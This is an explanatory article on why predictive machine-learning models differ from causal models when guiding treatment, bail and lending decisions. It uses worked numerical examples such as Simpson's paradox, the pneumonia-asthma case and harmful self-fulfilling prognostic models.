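# Causal models in high-stakes machine-learning decisions: medicine, law and finance

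## Predicting an outcome and choosing an action

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, such as how many deaths a drug prevents, how much crime a court prevents by keeping someone in jail, or how a higher interest rate changes the chance that a borrower repays. Machine learning mostly produces predictions instead. A program finds patterns in a large set of past records that link people's characteristics to what later happened to them, then applies those patterns to new people. Hospitals, courts and lenders now use such predictions to help decide what to do about individual patients, defendants and applicants. A causal model for one of these decisions estimates the expected outcome of each action the decision-maker could take.

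Doctors, judges and lenders have to choose an action before they can observe its outcome. In England, according to *Identify the underlying true model from other models for clinical practice*, the treatment guidance body NICE recommends statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) for patients whose risk of cardiovascular disease is above 10% on the QRISK3 calculator. The doctor also needs to know how taking statins would change that risk. An American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues point out in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that, by law, this decision depends on what the defendant would do if released. A lender needs to know whether an applicant would repay a loan if given one.

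Statisticians call the outcomes a person would have under each available action the person's *potential outcomes*. The patient has one with the statin and one without it. The difference between them is the *treatment effect*, where "treatment" means any action whose effect is in question, such as a drug, a jail stay or a loan. Nobody can see both outcomes for the same person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and illustrated it with a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. The school sees the child's test score at the end of the year, but not the score the same child would have earned that year on the standard programme. We seem to see the effect of flicking a light switch directly, but only because we assume that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. We couldn't safely assume that if the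 light had been flickering on its own all evening.

Studies of people usually estimate a treatment's average effect across a group, instead of its effect on each individual, by comparing people who received the treatment with people who did not. Whether that comparison is fair depends on how the treated group came to receive it.

### Two hundred patients

In an invented example, two hundred patients have the same disease, half of them severely, and their doctors give a drug mostly to the patients who worry them most.

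| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 36 (45%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 37 (37%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

Severe patients died less often with the drug than without it, and so did mild patients. Yet the bottom row, which combines the two groups, makes the drug look more harmful than no treatment, since 37% of treated patients died against 20% of untreated patients. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, trace the paradox to a failure to see that the right analysis depends on what causes what. Severity made doctors more likely to prescribe the drug and patients more likely to die. Something that influences both the action and the outcome is a *confounder*.

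To remove the influence of severity, we can calculate how many of all 200 patients would have died under each action. If all of them had taken the drug, 45 of the 100 severe patients and 5 of the 100 mild ones would have died, or 25% overall. If none had taken it, 60 severe patients and 10 mild ones would have died, or 35% overall. The drug therefore lowers the risk of death by ten percentage points on average. The *conditional average treatment effect* (CATE) is the average effect among people who share the same recorded characteristics. Here it is a reduction of fifteen points for severe patients and five for mild ones.

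All of this is right only if severity is the sole confounder. Suppose the doctors had also avoided giving the drug to frail patients, and nobody had written down who was frail. Then the 45% and the 60% would themselves mix up the drug's effect with the effect of frailty, and no amount of staring at the table would expose the error. (The design of an analysis has to deal with this assumption and a few others, and a later section takes them up formally.)

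Data like these are *observational* because they record choices that people made for their own reasons. In a *randomised trial*, a coin toss determines each patient's treatment. If 200 patients were split evenly by chance, each arm would hold about 50 severe and 50 mild cases, and about 25 of the 100 treated patients would die, compared with about 35 of the 100 untreated. Comparing the two death rates would then give the right answer, even if frailty affected survival and nobody had measured it, because frail and robust patients would be equally likely to be treated.

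### Seeing and intervening

Let Y be the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), X what the records contain about a person, and a an action. An ordinary predictive model estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome among people in past records with characteristics X. Someone choosing an action needs E[Y under action a | X], the average outcome that people with characteristics X would have if they all received action a.

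For the severe patients in the table, E[Y | X] is 48%, because 48 of the 100 died. This is an average of the 45% risk with the drug and the 60% risk without it, weighted by how often doctors gave the drug, so it is not a patient's risk under either action. In a hospital that gives the drug to only one severe patient in five, the same calculation would yield 57%, even with the same disease and drug. The 48% is a *risk under current care*. The 45% and the 60% are *predictions under intervention*, the term *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* uses for estimates of a patient's outcome under a stated treatment strategy. Models still more commonly predict risk under current care. According to *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a review from October 2026, most available models in that field estimate prognosis under the care patients happened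 to get.

Adding the treatment as a model input does not solve the problem by itself. A model given treatment but not severity would correctly predict death for 37% of the people who took the drug, because 80 of the 100 treated patients were severe and 20 were mild (0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 5% = 37%). If the hospital instead gave the drug to all 200 patients, half of them severe, 25% would die (0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 5% = 25%). The death rates for severe and mild patients are the same in both calculations, and only the weights differ. The 37% gives more weight to severe cases because seeing that a patient took the drug is evidence that the patient was very ill, while giving a patient the drug provides no such evidence.

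*Causal Foundation Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts a region's birth rate from its stork population. The two are correlated, so the model does well on every region it has data for, but a government could not raise the birth rate by importing storks.

A *causal diagram* shows the distinction. For the 200 patients, it has arrows from severity to the drug, from severity to death, and from the drug to death. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) defines an intervention as an operation on the diagram that sets a variable's value, removes the arrows pointing into that variable, and leaves everything else unchanged. Removing the arrow from severity to the drug turns the first of the two sums above into the second.

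Pearl opened with a harder example, in which farmers fumigate their fields against eelworms to raise the yield of oats and insist on choosing the fields themselves. Their choice depends on last year's worm population, which nobody measured. Pearl showed that an analyst can still recover the fumigant's total effect on yield if the worms are counted before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season. The result depends on the causal diagram being right, particularly about which arrows to leave out, because wherever an arrow is missing, the investigator assumes that one thing does not directly influence another.

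### Accuracy and decision rules

Developers usually judge a predictive model on two measures. *Ranking accuracy*, or AUC, is the chance that the model scores a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not, with ties counting half. *Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 48% of the people given a 48% risk of death should die. A model that used only severity, and so predicted 48% for severe patients and 9% for mild ones, would be perfectly calibrated on the 200 patients and have an AUC of about 0.74.

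In a second version of the invented records, 42 of the 80 treated severe patients die, as do 6 of the 20 untreated. Among the mild patients, 3 of the 20 treated die, as do 6 of the 80 untreated. The drug now raises the death rate from 30% to 52.5% in the severe group and from 7.5% to 15% in the mild group. But 48 severe patients and 9 mild patients still die in total, so the predictions, the calibration and the AUC are unchanged. This illustrates a sentence in *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026): "High predictive accuracy does not identify a causal effect". The same work also points out that a sound estimate of an average effect may be of little use for predicting what happens to one person.

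To choose between actions, we need to know how people fare under a *decision rule* (a "policy" in the technical literature), which assigns an action to each person based on their characteristics. In the original table, the doctors' choices led to 57 deaths. Giving the drug to every severe patient and no mild one would lead to 55, and giving it to everybody would lead to 50. Calculating those two totals requires the death rates under each action, which the model that predicted 48% and 9% does not provide. Developers do not often test models this way. *Risk prediction models for enteral feeding intolerance in critically ill patients*, a systematic review of models that predict which patients will tolerate tube feeding badly, found acceptable to excellent ranking accuracy but no study that formally evaluated whether using a model improved care or outcomes.

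### Where the two traditions came from

The idea of potential outcomes goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who was working on field trials of crop varieties in 1923. He imagined an unknown yield for every variety on every plot, of which the experimenter sees only one per plot. An English translation, *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, Dabrowska and Speed), appeared in 1990. Donald Rubin had applied the same idea to observational data in 1974, without knowing of Neyman's definition. In *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (Li and Mealli, 2014), Rubin recalls proposing this use to Neyman over lunch in Berkeley in the mid-1970s. Neyman answered that "causality is far too speculative in nonrandomized settings" and suggested they talk about astronomy.

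Causal diagrams developed separately, from Wright's path analysis in the 1920s, and the computer scientist Pearl made them into a general method. Advocates of diagrams and of potential outcomes have argued a good deal. In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, Imbens (2019), an economist from the potential-outcomes side, granted that diagrams make complicated questions with many variables easier to answer, but complained that the books promoting them offered toy models instead of real empirical studies. Imbens also noted that the method gives the answer if the researcher supplies the full causal graph. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues, 2025) works through cases that favour each side. Ordinary causal diagrams cannot contain loops, so they have trouble with two variables that influence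 each other, while an analyst using potential outcomes can simply adjust for both. But a diagram can reveal that adjusting for a variable would introduce bias, even when it looks like a natural choice. For the 200 patients, the two approaches lead to the same arithmetic.

Neyman's reply to Rubin was close to the official position in statistics. Hernán and colleagues describe how the founders of modern statistics ruled, early in the twentieth century, that data could support causal conclusions only when they came from randomised experiments. Many scientists went on asking causal questions of observational data, though their training had not prepared them for it, and some of the results were bad. For example, a generation of doctors believed that hormone therapy after the menopause protected women from heart disease.

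Machine learning then widened the gap for a practical reason. Given a large dataset, an algorithm and a way of scoring its answers, prediction can run almost without human judgment, because the predictions can be checked against the true answers. Causal estimates can't be checked this way. Hernán and colleagues had their students compete to build the best predictive model, but found that they could not hold the same contest for causal estimates. Teams with different medical knowledge reached different answers, and the data often could not show which was closest. Expert knowledge is needed where an algorithm alone would go wrong. Birthweight, for example, is strongly associated with both smoking in pregnancy and infant death, so an automatic procedure will adjust for it. But smoking lowers birthweight, and adjusting for birthweight makes smoking appear to benefit small babies.

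*Causal Inference Isn't Special* (2025) argues that prediction and causal inference both generalise from cases with known outcomes to cases without them, so causal inference is prediction with extra structure. This is a fair description, since finding the drug's effect on the 20 untreated severe patients means predicting their death rate under the drug from the 80 severe patients who took it. The two tasks still differ in how their predictions can be checked. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but nobody will ever learn how many of those 20 patients the drug would have saved. The case for the causal prediction therefore has to rest on an argument about why the doctors treated some patients and not others.

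### Decisions that need only a prediction

Some choices do not require the effect of the action on the outcome at all. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two people with an interest in rain. One faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance; the other sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. Let π be the payoff, Y the rain and a the action. The value of doing a little more of a is then

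dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a).

For the rain dance, the direct payoff ∂π/∂a is zero, so the decision depends on the causal question of whether dancing brings rain, ∂Y/∂a. For the umbrella, ∂Y/∂a is zero because umbrellas do not influence the weather. The decision then depends on ∂π/∂a, how useful an umbrella is, which anybody can work out once they know how likely rain is.

Their real example is hip and knee replacement among older Americans. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes painful months, so it makes sense only for someone who will live long enough to benefit. Of the 98,090 patients in their sample, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 24% of the tenth their model rated riskiest. They concluded that better prediction would spare many people a futile operation. This conclusion still depends on causal assumptions from outside the model.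 The economists left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself may cause some of them. They also had to argue that the riskiest patients were not the ones with the most to gain, using visits to doctors for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections as rough evidence.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues also count the decisions of judges and lenders as umbrella cases, with some justification. A judge can assume that a jailed defendant will not commit a burglary, and a lender knows that a refused applicant will not default, which leaves one unknown in each case. That unknown is a potential outcome, how this defendant would behave if released or this applicant if given the loan. It is missing for many people in the records, because courts observe pretrial crime only for defendants whom a judge released, and lenders observe repayment only from applicants whom someone approved.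 This problem of *selective labels* matters because judges and loan officers notice things that are never recorded. If judges released young men with long records only when they had a job and a supportive family, a model trained on the released defendants would learn that young men with long records are fairly safe, and would recommend releasing others who have neither.

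## How an accurate predictor can make decisions worse

Pneumonia put more than 900,000 Americans in hospital in 1987, at a cost of over three billion dollars. Treating mild cases at home would be cheaper and usually more comfortable for the patient, so in the mid-1990s a group of doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh tried to work out which patients could safely stay there. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals with pneumonia. The researchers built eight models on 9,847 of these patients to predict who would die in hospital, and tested them on the other 4,352. Patients predicted to survive would be candidates for home treatment. When the researchers set each model to pick out about 30% of the patients as survivors, fewer than 1.5% of those it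 picked had died.

One of the eight methods produced rules that a person could read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. The doctors on the project wanted no more than about 1% of the "low risk" patients to die. Since sending home someone who needs a hospital is a much worse mistake than admitting someone who doesn't, the researchers gave it a heavier weight. With a weight of 30 to 1, the rules labelled 1,521 test patients low risk, and 15 of those died. These rules classified only 45% of all patients correctly, against 90% for rules that weighted both mistakes equally. So the researchers already knew that accuracy alone was a poor measure for their decision.

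The rule that made the project famous appears in neither of these papers' examples. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that on one of the project's datasets the program learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors know asthma to be a danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the aggressive treatment there worked so well that they died less often than the average patient. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have taken asthmatics away from the care that was keeping them alive. (Caruana had worked on the original project. The 2015 paper gives no figures for intensive-care admissions, so the explanation rests on the word of people who were there.)

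The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics. The team still judged the networks too risky to use on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without the asthmatics, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended leaving them at home. The team used logistic regression instead, where anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it.

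Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the same 14,199 patients with a newer kind of readable model. It adds up a separate curve for each characteristic and a heat map for each of ten pairs of characteristics, so a doctor can inspect every term. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests (a standard method that averages many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The model again linked asthma to lower risk. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also get earlier care and more of it. They propose deleting such a term, or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

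### The dispute over the lesson

Caruana and colleagues use the case to argue for models that people can read and edit. Testing on held-out patients does not reveal the problem, because those patients received the same care as the patients in the training data. Learning the asthma pattern therefore improves a model's score on them.

*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) argues that this misses the main mistake. The researchers who built the models trained them to estimate how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, then wanted to use them to decide who would survive without it. Everyone in the database was an inpatient, so the models could estimate only the risk with hospital care.

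The original researchers knew this. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote that their model assumed that patients with very low mortality in hospital would not die more often if treated as outpatients. They added that such a model should ideally learn from both inpatients and outpatients, and planned to check theirs on a study that had followed both. Cooper and colleagues wanted validation before use, preferably in randomised trials. Lasko and colleagues criticise the 2015 paper for adjusting the weights by hand after finding patients for whom the assumption failed, instead of pointing out that the assumption was wrong. Later writers who cited only the 2015 paper blamed machine learning for missing the context.

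Lasko and colleagues explain the problem better, because editing a model can't supply information missing from its data. The records include no asthma patients at home, so someone who edits the asthma term has to decide without data how much asthma raises their risk. Editing also reaches only the terms that look wrong. Suppose low blood oxygen raises the risk of death a little in hospital, where patients receive oxygen, and a great deal at home. The model's curve would slope in the right direction but understate the risk at home, and a doctor reading it would have no reason to change it.

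But readable models did expose the problem, as Lasko and colleagues acknowledge, and a neural network with the same flaw might have gone into use. Caruana and colleagues also warn readers not to interpret their curves causally. The two sides come closer still in Caruana's later slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, which say the unedited pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. Insurers want to know what will happen to patients who get the usual care, which is what the model estimates. The slides also advise against leaving a suspicious characteristic out of the model at the start, probably because the model would then attribute part of the asthma pattern to related characteristics, such as wheezing, where it would be harder to find.

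### Predictions that come true because people act on them

If a hospital had sent asthmatics home on the model's advice, the model's accuracy would probably have fallen, because patients with low predicted risks would have started to die. In other cases, accuracy improves while patients are harmed. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to use it less. The centre decides to keep it for the patients with the longest expected survival, for whom the side effects seem worth bearing, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy,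 even though theirs are the tumours that respond to it.

To see what happens to the model's accuracy, suppose the centre sees 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. Of the patients with slow tumours, 70% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40% survive six months if treated and 20% if not.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
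| Slow tumours: survivors out of 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Fast tumours: survivors out of 100 | 40 | 20 |
| All survivors out of 200 | 110 | 90 |
| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The model predicts a 70% chance of survival for patients with slow tumours and a 40% chance for patients with fast ones. When a model puts people into only two groups, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who were in the group with the higher predicted chance and the share of the dead who were in the other group. Before the change, 70 of the 110 survivors had slow tumours (64%) and 60 of the 90 who died had fast ones (67%), which gives an AUC of 0.65. Afterwards the shares are 70 of 90 (78%) and 80 of 110 (73%), which gives 0.75. Survival among patients with fast tumours has halved, and the AUC has risen because the patients with the lower predicted chance of survival now die more often.

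The centre could have followed the experts' advice without anybody losing six months of life. If it had treated only the fast tumours, 110 patients would still have survived and 100 would have been spared the side effects. To find that rule, it needed to know how much radiotherapy changed survival in each group. It could not have learned this from its records, because everyone in them had been treated.

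Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite small cell lung cancer as a case where doctors already reason like the centre in the example. Prognostic scores such as the Manchester score exist partly to keep doctors from overtreating patients with a poor outlook, whose treatment is expected to be futile. This shows that the decision rule is realistic, but not that the score has harmed anyone, which depends on whether the withheld treatment would have worked.

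### When a model is both harmful and self-fulfilling

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove results about a simplified setting. Each patient has one recorded characteristic with two possible values, such as a slow or a fast tumour. There is one treatment, which a patient either gets or doesn't, and one outcome, which either happens or doesn't. In the past, doctors ignored the characteristic and treated either everybody or nobody. The new rule treats a patient when the model's predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold that lies between the two groups' predictions. One group therefore gets the treatment and the other doesn't, so exactly one group's treatment changes, whichever way the doctors behaved before. The proportions of the two groups stay the same.

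A model and its threshold are together called *self-fulfilling* if the model's AUC is at least as high after deployment as before. They are called *harmful* if one of the groups has a worse expected outcome under the new rule than under the old one. Only that group's treatment has changed, so harm to it also makes the average outcome worse.

The AUC rises when the outcome rates of the two groups move apart and falls when they move closer together. An appendix to a 2023 preprint of the paper proves this by writing the AUC as the average of the two proportions used above and changing one group's rate at a time. The AUC moves in the same direction as the rate of the group with the higher prediction, and in the opposite direction to the rate of the group with the lower prediction. The proof assumes that both rates are strictly between 0 and 1.

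A sufficient condition for a self-fulfilling model is that the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups. The new rule gives the treatment to the group with the higher predicted probability, so either that group has gained the treatment and its outcome rate has risen, or the lower group has lost the treatment and its rate has fallen. In both cases the AUC can't fall. If the treatment makes the outcome less likely in both groups, the AUC always falls. When the outcome is a good one, such as survival, any treatment that helps both groups meets the condition. The condition doesn't depend on the model's initial AUC.

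A new treatment rule based on a model's predictions harms a group if it takes away a treatment that was helping that group, or gives the group a treatment that makes its outcome worse. This condition does not depend on the model's performance on past data, including data from other hospitals.

Combining the two results gives eight cases, depending on whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, what doctors did before, and whether the AUC rose or fell.

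| Predicted outcome and new rule | Past rule | If the AUC rises, deployment was | If the AUC falls, deployment was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome; treat patients likely to have it | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Good outcome; treat patients likely to have it | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad outcome; treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
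| Bad outcome; treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy centre, in the top row, used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with a good outlook. Nothing changed for those patients, so a higher AUC can only mean that the patients it no longer treats are doing worse.

The bottom row covers a more familiar use of risk scores, in which doctors start giving a preventive drug to people at high risk of a heart attack. Suppose that, without the drug, 20 of every 100 high-risk people and 5 of every 100 low-risk people have a heart attack, and that the drug halves the high-risk figure to 10. Among 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk people, heart attacks fall from 25 to 15. The AUC also falls, from 0.67 to 0.59, because the two groups' risks are now closer. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this kind of model "beneficial self-defeating". A hospital that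 monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was preventing heart attacks.

They suggest that this possibility could help explain a published evaluation in which a widely used commercial sepsis model performed poorly in hospital patients. The poor AUC could partly reflect doctors acting on the alerts. Lasko and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop in performance of the sepsis model from Epic, a seller of hospital record systems, to a more careful definition of sepsis in the new data. A low AUC alone can't show which explanation is right.

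To see how often harmful self-fulfilling models would arise, van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated the setting with many effect sizes and group sizes, considering only treatments that were beneficial on average. Harmful models with a stable or rising AUC appeared at ordinary effect sizes, and in some of them the AUC rose by more than 0.1. They also appeared when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. The harm in the radiotherapy example therefore does not depend on the patients with the worst outlook having the most to gain, because withholding an effective treatment from them is enough to cause it.

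### Calibration before and after

A check on calibration would have caught the radiotherapy problem. The model gives patients with fast tumours a 40% chance of survival, and after the change only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers assess calibration much less often than ranking accuracy. They also prove a theorem about it, which follows from a short calculation. For each group,

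new outcome rate − old outcome rate = (new treatment − old treatment) × (effect of the treatment in that group),

where treatment is 1 if the group gets it and 0 if it doesn't. For the fast tumours this is (0 − 1) × (0.40 − 0.20) = −0.20. A model that was calibrated on the old data predicts the old rates. It can stay calibrated only if the new rates equal the old ones, which means that the right-hand side must be zero in every group. So either the model didn't change that group's treatment, or it changed the treatment of people on whom the treatment has no effect.

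Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. This is slightly too broad, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the cancer centre had treated only the fast tumours, survival would have stayed at 70% and 40% and the model would have stayed perfectly calibrated, yet 100 patients would have avoided side effects that brought them no benefit. With that exception, the theorem holds in their setting. A model that improves the outcome it predicts must lose some calibration, although developers usually hope that their models will stay calibrated after deployment.

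In the radiotherapy example, updating the model would make matters worse, although many people recommend updates for models that have gone stale. After retraining on the new records, the model would predict 70% survival for slow tumours and 20% for fast ones. It would be calibrated again, its AUC would be 0.75, and the case for withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast tumours would look stronger. The new records would also include no treated patients with fast tumours, so nobody could learn from them that the treatment works.

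Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is narrow. They leave to future work characteristics with more than two values, decision rules without a threshold, and past practice that varied between patients. The last restriction is serious because in most hospitals doctors treated some patients and not others for reasons of their own, as in the example of the two hundred patients, and the table of eight cases doesn't apply there as it stands. The results also don't cover harm to a subgroup that the model's inputs don't identify. The evidence consists of proofs and simulations, with no patient data. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to judge whether a model already deployed without proper evaluation may have done damage. For new models they recommend methods that estimate outcomes under each treatment, and a randomised comparison of caregivers who have the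 model with caregivers who don't.

### Opposite effects, identical data

A better predictor would not have saved the cancer centre, because its model was already as good as its single input allowed. Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026), in *2-Step Agent*, give an example that shows how little predictive quality can reveal about a treatment. In their example X is a patient's recorded characteristic, which we can think of as a fitness score, A is the dose the patient received, and Y is the outcome, with higher values better. Let m be the average past dose and b the effect on Y of one more unit. Then

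A = m + random variation, and Y = X + b × A + random variation.

Doses are measured relative to a standard level, so a dose of −1 is one unit below standard. In one possible world, m = 1 and b = 1, so doctors gave more than the standard dose and each extra unit helped. In another, m = −1 and b = −1, so doctors gave less than the standard dose and each extra unit did harm.

Developers of prognostic models often leave out the dose. With only X and Y, the average outcome for patients with fitness x is x + b × m, which equals x + 1 in both worlds because 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1) are both 1. The spread around that average is also the same, because it depends only on the square of b. The two worlds therefore produce the same distribution of X and Y, and the best possible predictor in both is x + 1, which is perfectly calibrated. Yet raising the dose from 0 to 1 adds one point to a patient's expected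 outcome in one world and subtracts one in the other. A larger dataset or a more powerful algorithm would only produce a more precise estimate of x + 1.

Someone who uses the predictor to choose a treatment has to rely on beliefs about how doctors treated patients in the past. Nyberg and colleagues imagine a clinician whose model predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the patients in the training data received minimal treatment, heavy treatment might extend the patient's life. If they received the heaviest treatment available, it would be kinder to offer palliative care.

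In their numerical example, the treatment helps, and a doctor who expects a gain of about one point per unit plans to raise the dose. For a patient with a fitness of 1, the model correctly predicts an outcome of 2. But the doctor wrongly believes that past patients averaged one unit below the standard dose. On that belief the prediction should equal 1 − b, where b is the treatment's effect per unit, so a prediction of 2 implies that b is −1. The doctor concludes that the treatment is harmful and keeps the dose at 0. The patient's expected outcome is now 1, when it would have been 2 without the model. If the developers had told the doctor that past patients averaged one unit above the standard, the same prediction would have implied that b is 1, and the doctor would have raised the dose.

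Nyberg and colleagues also ran simulations with an idealised decision-maker who revises beliefs as probability theory requires. When this decision-maker was wrong only about how well the treatment worked, seeing a prediction corrected the error, and patients did better than they would have without the model. When the mistaken belief was about past dosing, the prediction could distort an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, and patients did worse. The simulations use artificial data, simple linear relationships and a single prediction, and real doctors may not reason this way. Still, they show that careful reasoning doesn't prevent this harm, since the simulated decision-maker makes no errors of logic. Nyberg and colleagues argue for fully documenting the training data and for training the people who use the model. Recent reporting guidelines for prediction models already ask developers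 to describe the treatments that patients received, and a later section compares ways of accounting for those treatments in the model.

Recording the dose would be enough to tell these two worlds apart, because in both the doses varied for reasons unrelated to the patients' health. It would not be enough for the two hundred patients if nobody had recorded who was severely ill. The recorded deaths could have come from a drug that lowers the risk of death by ten percentage points, if doctors gave it mostly to severely ill patients, or from one that raises the risk by seventeen points, if they decided by coin toss. To determine which drug it was, someone would have to find out how the doctors had decided whom to treat.

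## Choosing the quantity the decision needs

The first step in building a model for a decision is to write down the decision, because it determines what the model has to estimate. Statisticians call the exact quantity an analysis aims to estimate its *estimand*. "Ten-year risk of heart disease" is too vague to be an estimand, because the risk depends on whether the patient takes statins during those years. A developer could mean the risk if the patient takes none, if the patient starts today, or if doctors keep prescribing as they do now.

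*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a full definition of the quantity a medical model predicts should include. The patients should be people who need a decision and for whom every option is open. The definition should also specify when the doctor will use the model, which patient characteristics the doctor will know then, the outcome and the period it covers, and the treatment options. For the treatment options, developers have to separate a choice made once from one that continues. A patient who doesn't start a statin today may start one next year. Taking no statin for ten years is a different plan, with a higher risk if statins work.

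### Four candidates

Most decisions require one of four quantities. The table gives each for the two hundred invented patients, whose doctors gave a drug mostly to severe cases.

| Quantity | Severe patients | Mild patients | A decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under current care | 48% | 9% | How many beds to plan for |
| Risk under no action | 60% | 10% | Who can safely go without the drug |
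| Risk under each action | 60% without, 45% with | 10% without, 5% with | Whether a particular patient should take the drug |
| Treatment effect | 15 points lower | 5 points lower | Who should get a drug in short supply |

Risk under current care suits decisions that don't change anyone's treatment. Researchers often call the risk under no action the *baseline risk*. For a lender, the equivalent is the risk of default if the applicant gets the loan. The treatment effect matters most when a resource is scarce. If the hospital had only 100 doses, giving them to the severe patients would prevent 15 deaths, compared with 5 if the mild patients got them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) explains that, with a fixed budget, the rule with the best average outcome treats the people with the largest effects.

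The size of a treatment's effect leaves out information that matters to a single patient's choice. One drug might lower a risk from 60% to 55% and another from 6% to 1%. Both lower it by five percentage points, but a patient could reasonably accept harsh side effects for the second and not for the first. Van Geloven and colleagues therefore regard the risks with and without treatment as more complete information than the difference between them.

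They add that knowing one of the two risks is sometimes enough. If the risk without treatment is low, the patient may not need treatment however well it works, and if the outlook is poor even with treatment, the doctor may decide against it. Arithmetic supports both rules, but only when the risk is close to 0% or 100%. A patient whose untreated risk is 2% can gain at most two percentage points, and one whose risk of death with treatment is 97% can gain at most three, because the risk without it can't be higher than 100%. In the radiotherapy example, patients with fast tumours had a 60% risk of dying even if treated. Treatment could still have lowered their risk by up to 40 points, so their poor outlook didn't show that it was futile.

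Some researchers want a fifth kind of quantity, the probabilities that a treatment helps and that it harms a given patient. These probabilities depend on both of the patient's potential outcomes at once. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) discusses them.

### Three ways of mishandling past treatment

Medical records usually include patients who already received the treatment whose use a new model is meant to guide. Van Geloven and colleagues describe three common ways of handling these patients. Developers use the treatment as a model input, keep only the treated or only the untreated patients, or ignore the treatment. In each case, users may mistake the output for a prediction under intervention.

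The PREDICT equations, derived from the primary care records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimate a person's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. One input is whether the person takes drugs to lower blood pressure. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes these drugs, and has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and a cholesterol ratio of 3.5, the estimate is 15%. Changing only the drug entry to "no" lowers the estimate to 11%.

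She would be unwise to stop taking the drugs. Many people who take them have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk but isn't among the model's inputs. The second calculation also keeps her blood pressure at 120, though it would probably rise if she stopped. A woman who has that pressure without drugs is probably healthier than one who needs drugs to reach it.

Other inputs can be consequences of the treatment. During the covid pandemic, researchers fitted a model of covid deaths to the records of more than 17 million British adults on the OpenSAFELY platform. The model linked smoking to a lower risk of death. The researchers warned against reading this link as causal, but French policymakers at first did, and nearly left smokers out of the measures for shielding vulnerable people.

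The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes and which probably makes covid more dangerous. Comparing smokers with non-smokers who have equally healthy lungs hides the harm that smoking does through the lungs. That alone could make smoking look harmless, but not protective. The 2024 preprint of *The risks of risk assessment* describes a second mechanism that could make it look protective. Non-smokers with lung disease are more likely than smokers with it to have some other cause, perhaps a genetic one, that may also make covid deadlier. Among people with lung disease, smokers would then look safer than non-smokers.

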